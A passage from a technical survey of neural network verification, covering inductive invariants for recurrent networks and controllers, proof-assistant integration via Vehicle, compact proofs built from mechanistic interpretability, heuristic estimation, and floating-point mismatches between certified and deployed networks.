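A person supplies the template m ≤ α(t − 1), and the program finds α = 3 by bisection. If some step breaks the condition, the bound is too tight and α has to rise. If every step preserves the condition but the property still fails, the bound is too loose and α has to fall. A search that starts with α between −8 and 8 goes as follows.

| α | Does every step preserve the bound? | Largest output it allows at step 5 | What the program does |
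|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | | raises α |
| 4 | yes | 19 | lowers α |
| 2 | no | | raises α |
| 3 | yes | 15 | reports a proof |

Any α in [3, 3.25) would have worked. In theory-exploration terms, each row is a conjecture, and the way its proof fails determines the next conjecture.

With several memory values, the bounds depend on each other. Suppose one memory follows the rule m1 := ReLU(m1 + m2 − x), and the program proposes m1 ≤ 8(t − 1) and m2 ≤ 0. The new m1 is then at most 8(t − 1) + 3, which is below the required 8t. If the bound on m2 is wrong and the program loosens it to 2(t − 1), the new m1 could be as large as 10(t − 1) + 3. This exceeds 8t from the fourth step on, so the bound on m1 no longer follows. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer solver to choose all the bounds of a layer together.

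Linear templates also miss simple invariants. If the network halves its memory at each step and adds the input x, m := ReLU(0.5·m + x), then m ≤ 6 is an invariant because 0.5·6 + 3 = 6. The tightest bound that fits the template is m ≤ 3(t − 1), which allows outputs up to 31.5 at step 20.

### Results on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues tested their tool, RnnVerify, on six networks of about 220 neurons each that identify which of 20 people is speaking. For each query, the tool checked whether changing each input value by at most 0.01 at every step could raise the second-ranked speaker above the first. Testing 25 inputs on each network, at every sequence length from 2 to 20 steps, gave 2,850 queries.

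RnnVerify proved robustness for 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, or 67%. It finished every query, with a median time of 5.4 seconds and a maximum of about 95 minutes. The other 931 queries remain open, because the networks may not be robust on them or the linear invariants may be too weak to prove it. The tool proved fewer properties for longer sequences. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the bounds keep growing with time but the neurons' values usually do not, as in the halving example.

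The comparison with unrolling used a smaller network because the unrolling tool, RNSVerify, could not handle the others. For a sequence of 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. The properties were limited, however, because each query covered only one rival speaker out of 19, and each original input stayed constant over time, unlike speech.

Later work has mostly tried to tighten the bounds. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, point out that approximation errors accumulate as they pass through the network's memory. Their method splits undecided neurons into cases, as branch and bound does, but only at the time steps that contribute most to the result. On image and pen-stroke data, it proved more properties than the same bounds without splitting, but took longer to run.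 It improves proofs about given sequences but does not replace an invariant for sequences of unlimited length.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A controller reads the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and outputs an action that affects the next state. The network may have no memory of its own, but the system's state carries over from step to step, so we can again use an invariant. Let next(x) be the state that follows x under the network's control. A barrier certificate is a function B that meets three conditions:

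```
B(x) ≤ 0                             for every starting state x
B(x) > 0                             for every unsafe state x
if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next(x)) ≤ 0
```

By induction, B is never positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A Lyapunov certificate is a function V that shows progress towards a target state, which we can place at 0:

```
V(0) = 0
V(x) > 0                for every other state x
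V(next(x)) < V(x)       for every other state x
```

For example, suppose a system's state x is a single number that grows by half at each step unless the controller acts, so next(x) = 1.5·x + u, where u is the controller's output. If the controller is a small ReLU network that computes u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x, then next(x) = 0.5·x. The distance from 0 halves at each step, so V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov certificate.

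Now suppose a disturbance of up to 1 in either direction acts at each step. No Lyapunov certificate exists, because the disturbance can push the system away from the target. But B(x) = |x| − 2 is still a barrier certificate if the system starts within 2 of the target and only states beyond 3 are unsafe. If |x| ≤ 2, the next state is at most 0.5·2 + 1 = 2 from the target.

### Learning a certificate

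For more complicated systems, V can be a second neural network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli train it together with the controller, in a loop between a learner and a verifier:

```
train the controller and V on sampled states
repeat:
    search for states where V fails to fall, and train on those too
    have the verifier check every cell of the region
    if V falls everywhere:  stop, the certificate holds
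    else:  add the verifier's counterexamples to the training states
```

The search for violations follows the slope of V(next(x)) − V(x), so it needs much less computation than the verifier. The verifier divides the region into boxes, replaces the system's nonlinear equations with linear bounds in each box, and solves a mixed-integer program for the largest possible increase in V.

The design of V can remove some of this work. One of Ledesma Martin and Pauli's options is

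```
V(x) = ReLU(g(x) − g(0)) + ε·‖x‖
```

where g is any trained network, ε is a small positive number and ‖x‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the state's coordinates. V is then zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever weights training produces. The verifier has to prove only that V falls.

After the verifier succeeds on a region X, the induction still needs one more argument, because a step could leave X for a state with a lower V that the verifier has not checked. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore take a larger region that contains every state reachable from X in one step. They compute the smallest value c* that V takes in the part of this region outside X, and keep only the states in X with V below c*. V decreases on each step from these states, so it stays below c* and the next state cannot lie outside X. By induction, the system never leaves the smaller set.

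Near the target, the decrease in V approaches zero and rounding can hide it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the check, so their proof does not show that the system converges exactly to the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) checks this neighbourhood separately, with a standard test on the system's linear approximation there. For the rest of the region it uses dReal, a solver that handles nonlinear functions by allowing a small numerical tolerance.

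The systems in these experiments are small. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use an inverted pendulum and a path-following vehicle, each with two state variables. The other study controls a levitated iron ball, which has three. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) covers six systems and speeds up the proofs by running branch and bound on graphics processors, but reports that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025), which certifies systems with random disturbances, also reports rapid growth.

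Three dimensions are hard even for verifiers that handle images with thousands of pixels, because an image query usually covers a tiny box around one image, while a certificate has to hold across the whole region where the system operates. If we cut each dimension into 50 intervals, a two-dimensional region has 2,500 cells, a three-dimensional one has 125,000, and a ten-dimensional one has about 10¹⁷.

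### A car in a crosswind

A person who understands the system can often write down an invariant without any training. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, give an example that a proof assistant can check completely. A car drives along a straight road six metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. The wind speed can change by at most 1 at each step. The car's position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres. A neural network receives the current and the previous sensor reading and outputs a change in sideways velocity. With a prime for each new value, one step is

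```
wind'     = wind + shift
position' = position + velocity + wind'
sensor'   = position' + error'
velocity' = velocity + controller(sensor', sensor)
```

The claim is that the car never leaves the road, so the position always stays between −3 and 3. The claim is not an invariant by itself, because a car at position 3 that is moving outwards will leave the road at the next step. As with the law about reversing lists, the induction needs a stronger statement. One that works is

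```
|position| ≤ 3    and    |position + velocity + wind| < 2
```

This holds at the start if the car is in the middle of the road with no wind and no sideways velocity. To show that each step preserves it, we need one lemma about the network:

```
if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25
```

The new position equals position + velocity + wind + shift, so it is less than 2 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. Both sensor readings are then within 3.25 metres of the centre, and the lemma applies. It means that the controller's output is sensor − 2·sensor' + d, for some d smaller than 1.25 in size. Since velocity + wind' equals position' − position, we get

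```
position' + velocity' + wind'
    = position' + (position' − position) + sensor − 2·sensor' + d
    = (sensor − position) − 2·(sensor' − position') + d
```

The two differences in brackets are sensor errors, so the absolute value of the total is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2. This completes the induction, so the car stays on the road however long it drives.

This argument does not depend on how the controller works. The controller could have a million weights or be the formula y − 2x, which satisfies the lemma with d = 0. The proof is also subject to the model's simplifications. The model limits how fast the wind changes but not how strong it becomes, so the car may need an ever larger sideways velocity to cancel it.

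### Vehicle and the embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues developed Vehicle, a language that lets a solver such as Marabou prove the lemma about the network and a proof assistant do the induction over time. Both tools are used because the solver cannot do the induction and a proof assistant handles networks poorly. Daggitt and colleagues report that the largest networks verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons.

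The two tools use different units. The proof assistant uses positions in metres, but the network takes inputs between 0 and 1, so the software converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8. This is another case of the embedding gap, the mismatch between meaningful quantities in the problem and the numbers the network receives. If someone states the lemma by hand in both tools and makes a mistake in the conversion, both proofs may succeed even though the two versions of the lemma don't match.

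With Vehicle, the user writes the lemma once, in metres, together with the conversion. Vehicle then translates it into two solver queries, one for each way to violate the lemma. As Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues show, the query for a value that is too low is

```
0.09375 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.90625
0.09375 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.90625
16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75
```

The limit of 3.25 metres becomes (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625. Substituting x = 8·x0 − 4 and y = 8·x1 − 4 into the condition controller(x, y) + 2x − y ≤ −1.25 gives the last line. If Marabou finds no solution to either query, the lemma holds.

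Vehicle then exports the lemma to the proof assistant Agda. The exported file, which Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* prints in full, declares the controller as an unknown function from two numbers to one and contains no weights. When Agda reaches the lemma, it calls Vehicle to confirm that Marabou has proved it. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network and replaces the file. Agda does not check Marabou's reasoning, so an error in Marabou could still let a false lemma into the proof.

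In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues repeat the car proof in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. They also prove in Rocq that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time. Daggitt says in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (2026) that supporting another proof assistant takes about a thousand lines of code.

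The main alternative is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every possible state after one step, then after two, and so on. It needs no invariant, but it could not prove the theorem about the car. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues note that its guarantees usually cover only a limited number of steps and that it slows down quickly as this number grows.

### Continuous motion and sequences of road segments

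The medical device changes continuously, so it has no "next" state, and a condition on the rate of change replaces the induction step. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of a car approaching another that moves at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the closing speed and B the braking strength. The gap shrinks by v²/(2B) while the car brakes to match the other's speed, so the safety condition is p > v²/(2B).

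While the car brakes at strength B, the gap p shrinks at the closing speed v. The required distance v²/(2B) shrinks at the rate v·B/B, which is also v, so the margin p − v²/(2B) stays constant. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second and a braking strength of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres. If the gap is 45 metres, the cars are still 5 metres apart when their speeds match. The lemma about the network is that it brakes with at least strength B whenever the safety condition holds. A car that satisfies this lemma never stops braking, so this is only a toy example.

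*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a more realistic result with a theorem prover for continuous motion. A simulated highway car with a neural controller never collides with neighbouring cars, however long the trip is. The proof allows the car's reaction time to vary.

Induction can also be over the segments of a track instead of over time. Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues verified a controller for a model racing car that steers by laser distance measurements. They built tracks from five kinds of segments and gave each kind a precondition on how the car enters and a postcondition on how it leaves. If the car always leaves a segment in a way that satisfies the next segment's precondition, then it safely completes every track made of these segments. The proof is by structural induction on the list of segments.

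### Where the invariants come from

All of these proofs use induction over a structure that people can describe symbolically, and the learned component contributes a lemma about one step.

| Induction over | Invariant | Lemma about the learned component | Who or what finds the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| layers | each value lies in its interval | none | a person |
| steps of a recurrent network | m ≤ 3(t − 1) | one update preserves the bound | a search through a template |
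| steps of a pendulum | V stays below c* | V falls at each step | training |
| steps of the car in the wind | position + velocity + wind stays within 2 of 0 | the output is within 1.25 of y − 2x | a person |
| track segments | the car enters each segment safely | the car leaves each segment safely | an automatic search |

*Intersymbolic AI* (Platzer, 2024) offers an explanation for this division. Every symbol in a logical formula has a meaning, so we can take the formula apart and reason about the pieces, whereas a single weight in a network has no clear meaning. The quantity position + velocity + wind has a physical meaning because it is where the car will be next if the wind stays the same. A person can therefore think of it, but nobody would find it by reading the controller's weights.

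Proving a proposed invariant has become much easier than finding one. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) splits the check into one part about the network and one about its surroundings, linked by an automatically generated condition called a bridge. This cut the time for some proofs from hours to seconds. Checking everything at once timed out after an hour for every network with more than two layers of 56 neurons. A person must still supply the invariant, and the paper leaves generating it automatically to future work. *LLM2Cert* (2026) has a language model propose certificates, which an automatic solver or Lean then checks.

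Theory exploration could help with this step. In the car example, suppose the sensor has no error and the controller outputs exactly y − 2x. The calculation above then gives position + velocity + wind = 0 after every step. A program such as QuickSpec could find this equation by testing states from simulated runs, since the equation uses only those three quantities and addition. Someone would still have to work out how far sensor errors and the network's deviations from y − 2x can move the sum away from 0.

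## Does understanding a network's mechanism make the proof shorter?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs from its weights. Gross and colleagues used such an explanation to shorten proofs about 151 transformers they had trained to output the maximum of four numbers between 0 and 63. They estimate that running one of these networks on every input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. This gives the network's exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. A proof that uses part of the explanation takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average.

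### From an explanation to a bound

The method starts with a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The researchers prove once, for every network with the same architecture, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then completes the proof of a lower bound on that network's accuracy, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations in the run. A program could always return 0, which would be correct but useless. It could also compute the exact accuracy by trying every input, but that would be slow.

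An explanation suggests which calculations the program can skip. Since no explanation fits the weights exactly, the program has to assume that whatever it skips takes the values that would reduce accuracy most. A wrong explanation can therefore lower the bound but can't make it false. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and proofs as a way to measure how much compression an explanation achieves.

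### How the network finds the maximum

Each of the 151 networks has a single attention head, which gives each of the four input numbers a score. The head exponentiates the scores, scales the results to add up to 1, and uses them as weights to combine information about the numbers.

Gross and colleagues found that the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number. It rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. On the input (5, 30, 31, 12), the number 31 gets about 77% of the weight, 30 gets 23%, and the other two get almost nothing.

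The head then copies what it attends to. When all its attention is on one number, that number scores about 22 points higher than the other answers do on average. If we use this average for 30 and 31, then 31 scores higher than 30 by about 0.77·22 − 0.23·22, or 12 points. The last number in the input also affects the answer through a path that bypasses the head, but typically by only about 2.5 points.

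The same averages show where mistakes are likely. On (30, 30, 31, 30), the three copies of 30 together get 47% of the weight, so 31's lead shrinks to about 1.5 points, which the direct path could reverse. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 has all four numbers that small.

### The cubic proof

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the input (5, 20, 40, 12), and ignore the small effects of position for now. The network is right if every wrong answer scores below 40. For a given wrong answer, let L be its score minus the score of 40. If we multiply L by the total of the exponentials, which is positive, we get a sum with one term for each number:

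```
L × (total of the exponentials) = h(5) + h(20) + h(40) + h(12)
```

Suppose the network is right on the simpler inputs (5, 5, 40, 12) and (20, 20, 40, 12). Then 2·h(5) + h(40) + h(12) and 2·h(20) + h(40) + h(12) are both negative. The sum above is their average, so it is negative too, and the network is right on the original input.

Each simpler input contains at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations. For each one, the program tries every possible number of copies of the third number and assumes the worst about their order. The number of combinations doesn't grow with the length of the input, so the same strategy works on longer inputs. For networks that find the maximum of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy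 on average.

The cubic proof needs little knowledge of the trained weights. The lemma about averages holds for every one-layer attention-only transformer, and the only fact the proof takes from the explanation is that position barely matters.

### The sub-cubic proofs

To avoid looping over 64³ combinations, the program has to use more of the explanation. The network gives little weight to numbers far below the maximum, so the program treats them all alike, assuming that each one affects the answer as badly as any such number could. It also uses the direct path's worst case over all possible last numbers, instead of pairing each last number with each maximum.

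Taking worst cases separately can be very wasteful. Suppose two parts of a network contribute f and g, and both depend on the same number y, while g also varies slightly with another number:

```
           f      g
y = 0      0      10 or 10.2
y = 1      10     0 or 0.2
```

The smallest possible total is 10, but the separate minimums of f and g add up to 0. We can fix this by moving the average of g for each y into f. Then f becomes 10.1 in both rows and g varies only by ±0.1, so the separate minimums give 10.1 − 0.1 = 10. This helps only if g depends mostly on y, which is the kind of fact an explanation provides. The table shows how much it matters, with accuracies averaged over the 151 networks.

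| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

Understanding the mechanism shortens the proof, but each further saving weakens the guarantee. The last step, from cubic to sub-cubic, cuts the computation by a factor of 16 and lowers the bound by 25 percentage points. The guarantee is also stronger when the explanation fits the network better. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues got higher bounds for networks whose attention scores came closer to depending on size alone.

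The researchers could not shorten the calculation for copying. The program still multiplies out the whole 64-by-64 table of how much attending to each number raises each answer's score, because they had no simpler account of how the weights produce that table.

### Why small errors can empty a bound

Attention depends on the differences between scores, so the program must bound how much the unexplained part of the scores can change them. This part is a product of four matrices. In the slides by Gross and colleagues, multiplying the matrices out shows that two entries in a row differ by at most about 1.8. Bounding the error one matrix at a time takes less compute but gives a limit of about 97, which is 54 times as large. With a limit that loose, the unexplained part could reverse any tendency to attend to larger numbers, and the guaranteed accuracy falls to almost nothing.

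For example, multiplying the row (1, −1) by a matrix whose two rows are both (3, 2) gives (0, 0), because the second row cancels the first. The entries of the result don't differ, but a method that uses only the fact that the entries in each row of the matrix differ by 1 has to allow for a difference of 1 + 1 = 2. In a longer product, the next step starts from this overestimate.

Interval bounds lose information in the same way. Splitting into cases would recover it, but here that would bring back the work the proof is meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors that look random don't accumulate. If so, a proof either does the full calculation or assumes the worst case.

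### Networks that combine permutations

Researchers can also use a compact proof to decide between rival explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which gives 14,400 possible input pairs. Earlier researchers had published two explanations of such networks. In the one by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, each neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a certain block, such as the rearrangements that move the first object to the second place.

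Wu and colleagues found that, in an idealised version of the network, the score of an answer z for inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹·z·y⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x. For the correct answer z = x·y, this combination is always the rearrangement that moves nothing. So if the idealised network is right on one pair of inputs, it is right on all 14,400 pairs, and a single run is enough to check it.

The real network only approximates this symmetry, so the program also bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. It counts a pair as correct when the ideal network scores the right answer above every other answer by more than this possible error.

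The program took 0.75 seconds per network on average, while trying all pairs took 2.20 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but its guarantee was 0% for about half of the 100. Many of these failures were on networks that lacked the proposed structure. Inspection found 45 such networks, where, for example, some neurons the structure requires were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

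A program based on the block explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Stander and colleagues had supported that explanation by altering parts of the network and observing the effects. When Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that the explanation cannot fit, the effects went in the same direction. A wrong explanation is less likely to produce a good guarantee by accident than to match the results of such alterations, but a 0% guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false. Part of the explanation may be right, or the program may have assumed worse cases than necessary.

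### Modular addition as numerical integration

The maximum-of-four networks have no ReLU neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with 512 ReLU neurons, trained to add two numbers a and b modulo 59. Earlier work had shown that such networks represent numbers as angles, but treated the ReLU layer as a black box.

They found that the layer approximates an integral. For each of a few frequencies k, the contribution to the score of an answer c is close to a multiple of

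```
∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))
```

with φ running from −π to π. The right side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, which is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and its weights determine the rectangle's position and width.

This gives an error bound without running the network on any input. The curve's slope is at most 2, once we set aside a linear part that is easy to handle exactly. The area of a rectangle of width w centred on its neuron's angle therefore differs from the area under the curve by at most w²/2. Adding up these bounds takes one step per neuron, and the total holds for every a, b and c.

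In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. A bound below 1 shows that the explanation captures something real, but this one is more than ten times too loose. They attribute the looseness to not fully understanding how the rectangles are arranged, since overlaps in one place partly cancel gaps in another. They bounded the layer's output but did not turn the result into a guarantee of the network's accuracy.

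### Learning the explanation

People wrote all of these proof programs by hand for one kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof from an explanation that training produces. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activations in many layers of a model as a combination of shared "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The proof compares the real activations with this description one layer at a time:

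```
error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error in this layer
```

The same method would work for any model with a crosscoder, but errors can grow in every layer by a factor of K, the layer's Lipschitz constant. For the main test model, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple stories, the bound on the whole model was vacuous, though the bounds on single ReLU layers were not.

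Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. The proof treats the largest one exactly and counts the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature made up only 30% of the total at a typical neuron. Penalizing the rest during training raised the largest feature's share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by 20%. One can therefore train an explanation to be easier to use in a proof, much as one can train a network to have narrow interval bounds.

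### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour by itself. To test one, researchers usually fix everything outside it at constant values and compare its outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the two sets of outputs agree within a tolerance for every input in a region.

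For example, on the square of radius 0.1 around (1, −1) in the example network, we can keep v11 and v21 and fix v12 and v22 at 0, their values at the centre. Throughout the square, v22 is off and v12 is at most 0.2, so v21 and both outputs change by at most 0.2·0.2 = 0.04. With a tolerance of 0.05, the circuit {v11, v21} passes. At radius 0.8 it fails, because v12 can reach 1.6 and change the outputs by 0.32. Testing only the centre would show perfect agreement in both cases.

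Hadad and colleagues encode the question as one query about two copies of the network, one of which is reduced to the circuit. Another kind of guarantee allows the neurons outside the circuit to take any values that inputs in the region can produce, instead of fixing them at one set of values.

They also prove how small a circuit is, in several senses. A circuit can be larger than necessary even if removing any single component breaks it. Suppose a network's output is x2, and a circuit computes it as the exclusive-or of three components with values x2, x1 and x1. Removing any one component makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of x1 leaves x2, which is correct.

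A stronger guarantee that the result is small requires more queries to the verifier, and each query is a full verification problem. With 1,000 components, a binary search takes about 10 queries but proves only that at least one component of the result is necessary. Trying to remove each component once takes 1,000 queries. Repeating this until no single component can be removed may take on the order of a million.

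In experiments on image classifiers standard in verification research, the circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than circuits found by sampling. The guarantees cover only regions around chosen inputs, so they don't bound overall accuracy. They also certify which components matter, but not what those components do.

### Heuristic estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that the problem of accumulating errors may require giving up worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, has pursued this idea since Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set it out in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They want a procedure that estimates a quantity from a formal description, treating its parts as independent unless given an argument that they are related. Each new argument can change the estimate.

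The example network predicts class 1 on 3/7 (about 0.43) of the square where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. Its prediction depends on x1 − x2 and x1 + x2. Treating these as independent gives an estimate of 0.44. But they cannot both be close to 2, and accounting for this dependence lowers the estimate to the true value.

An estimate can account for errors cancelling. If a hundred independent errors are each 0.01 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, a proof has to allow for a total of 1, but a typical total is about 0.1. However, the estimate of 0.44 is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Someone who supplies only arguments that raise an estimate can mislead its users, and the errors may not be independent on inputs that an attacker chooses. Like an approximate law, such an estimate is also risky to use as a lemma.

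ARC also needs to know whether suitable arguments exist. Neyman's computational no-coincidence conjecture (2025) makes a version of this question precise for reversible circuits, which here means logic circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits without losing information. We call a circuit special if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros would have a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of giving such an output. For n = 10, we would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A special circuit should therefore have some structure that explains why there are none.

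The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts every special circuit when given a reasonably short text suited to that circuit, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever text it is given. The text need not be a proof, because the program may wrongly accept some circuits that are not special. If the program had to reject every circuit that is not special, the texts would be short proofs for a problem that most computer scientists believe has none. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and even if it is true, it doesn't provide a way to find the text.

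Results on trained networks are still modest. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probability of very rare outputs from language models with one, two or four layers. Estimates based on the distribution of the models' internal activations were more accurate than plain random sampling, but less accurate than a sampling method that concentrates on the inputs most likely to produce the output. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had also worked hard on one with 432 parameters, but did not fully understand it.

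### Who finds the explanation?

In the proofs about lists, missing lemmas such as associativity were exactly true. Explanations of networks can also supply exact lemmas, such as the one about averages in the cubic proof, but that lemma comes from the architecture. Facts that come from training, such as the symmetry in the permutation networks, hold only approximately. The proof has to bound the error in each of these facts, and on current evidence these errors limit the method more than a lack of proof ideas does.

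The explanations came from people who studied small networks whose task they already knew. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe compact proofs as a way to judge explanations that other methods produce, and note that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Among the automatic methods, Prophecy's rules and certified circuits identify which neurons matter but don't describe an algorithm, and crosscoders have so far given vacuous bounds for whole models.

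Automatic search suits this problem because we can score every proposed explanation by the accuracy it guarantees and the length of its proof. In the slides for Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), Gross asks whether, if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, we could build a trustworthy automated pipeline for finding explanations. We would not have to trust the source of an explanation, because a bad explanation only lowers the accuracy bound that the program computes from it. If a language model also wrote that program, someone would have to prove that the program never overstates accuracy. A proof assistant could check that proof, because the theorem is about ordinary code.

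## Does the certificate hold for the network that actually runs?

A developer typically trains a network in a framework such as PyTorch, exports it to an ONNX file, and gives that file to the verifier. Different software then runs the network on a server, a phone or a car's computer. The certificate covers the running network only if the export and this software preserve the network's function, or change it by less than the proof allows.

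### From the trained model to the running program

Some exporters run the model once on a sample input and record the operations it performs. Suppose a digit classifier first inverts any image that is mostly white. If the sample image is mostly black, the exported file contains no inversion step, so the verifier analyses a network that doesn't invert mostly white images. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons a proof may apply to something other than the deployed model.

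The file can also be ambiguous. Cordeiro and colleagues found that ONNX's documentation described convolution, the main operation in many image networks, in one sentence without a formula. It referred readers to software such as PyTorch for details of several other operations. A working group has begun to define a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

A mismatch may produce no error message. Suppose a layer gives each input a score for two classes and then adds a bias of 1 to class 1 and 0 to class 2. If we process two inputs together, the scores form a 2-by-2 table with one row per input. Software that adds the biases along the wrong side of the table still returns a table of the right shape:

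```
scores        biases added by class     biases added by input
0.2  0.5      1.2  0.5                  1.2  1.5
0.2  0.5      1.2  0.5                  0.2  0.5
```

The correct calculation predicts class 1 for both inputs, while the faulty one predicts class 2. A robustness proof for one calculation does not apply to the other.

The calculation can change again when the network runs. Compilers choose between several algorithms for convolution depending on the workload, and some runtimes merge neighbouring layers to save time. Camera noise and image processing also affect the result by changing the input before it reaches the network. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of this whole process that found a 6% difference in accuracy between platforms.

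### Rounding and the order of operations

Most proofs treat a network's values as exact real numbers. Deployed networks often use single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number and rounds after most operations. In the example network, the input (3, 2) gives v11 = 1 and v12 = 5. The input of v22 is then −0.5·1 + 0.1·5 = 0, so both outputs are 0 and the classes tie.

Single precision stores 0.1 as about 0.1000000015. A processor that rounds after every operation still computes 0.1·5 as exactly 0.5, so the classes tie. But many processors can multiply and add in one operation that rounds only once. With that operation, v22 is about 0.0000000075 and the network predicts class 2. So whether y1 ≥ y2 at (3, 2) depends on which instructions the processor uses.

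The order of additions matters too. Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵, single precision can store only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ leaves it unchanged:

```
((1 + 1) + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ = 2
((2²⁴ + 1) + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0
```

Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs, so the same program can return slightly different results for the same input on the same machine. These differences are usually tiny in an ordinary network, so they invalidate a certificate only if the certified margin is also tiny, or if someone has designed the network or chosen the input to exploit them.

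### Certificates that failed on ordinary networks

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) appears to be the first paper to produce wrong answers from verifiers systematically, although researchers had already noticed occasional ones. Jia and Rinard trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and certified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They adjusted the brightness of test images until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched the certified region for an image that the running network misclassified.

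Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each of the two data sets on five implementations of convolution. They found a misclassified image inside the certified region in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation that uses the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 failures. These numbers don't estimate how often certificates fail in general, because Jia and Rinard deliberately adjusted the images' brightness to produce borderline cases.

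Looser verifiers are less exposed to this problem. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the borderline versions. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the input, they obtained a false certificate from CROWN too.

Jia and Rinard reject the simple precaution of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has proved that the gap is large enough, and a network can magnify rounding errors by any factor. They discuss three better options.

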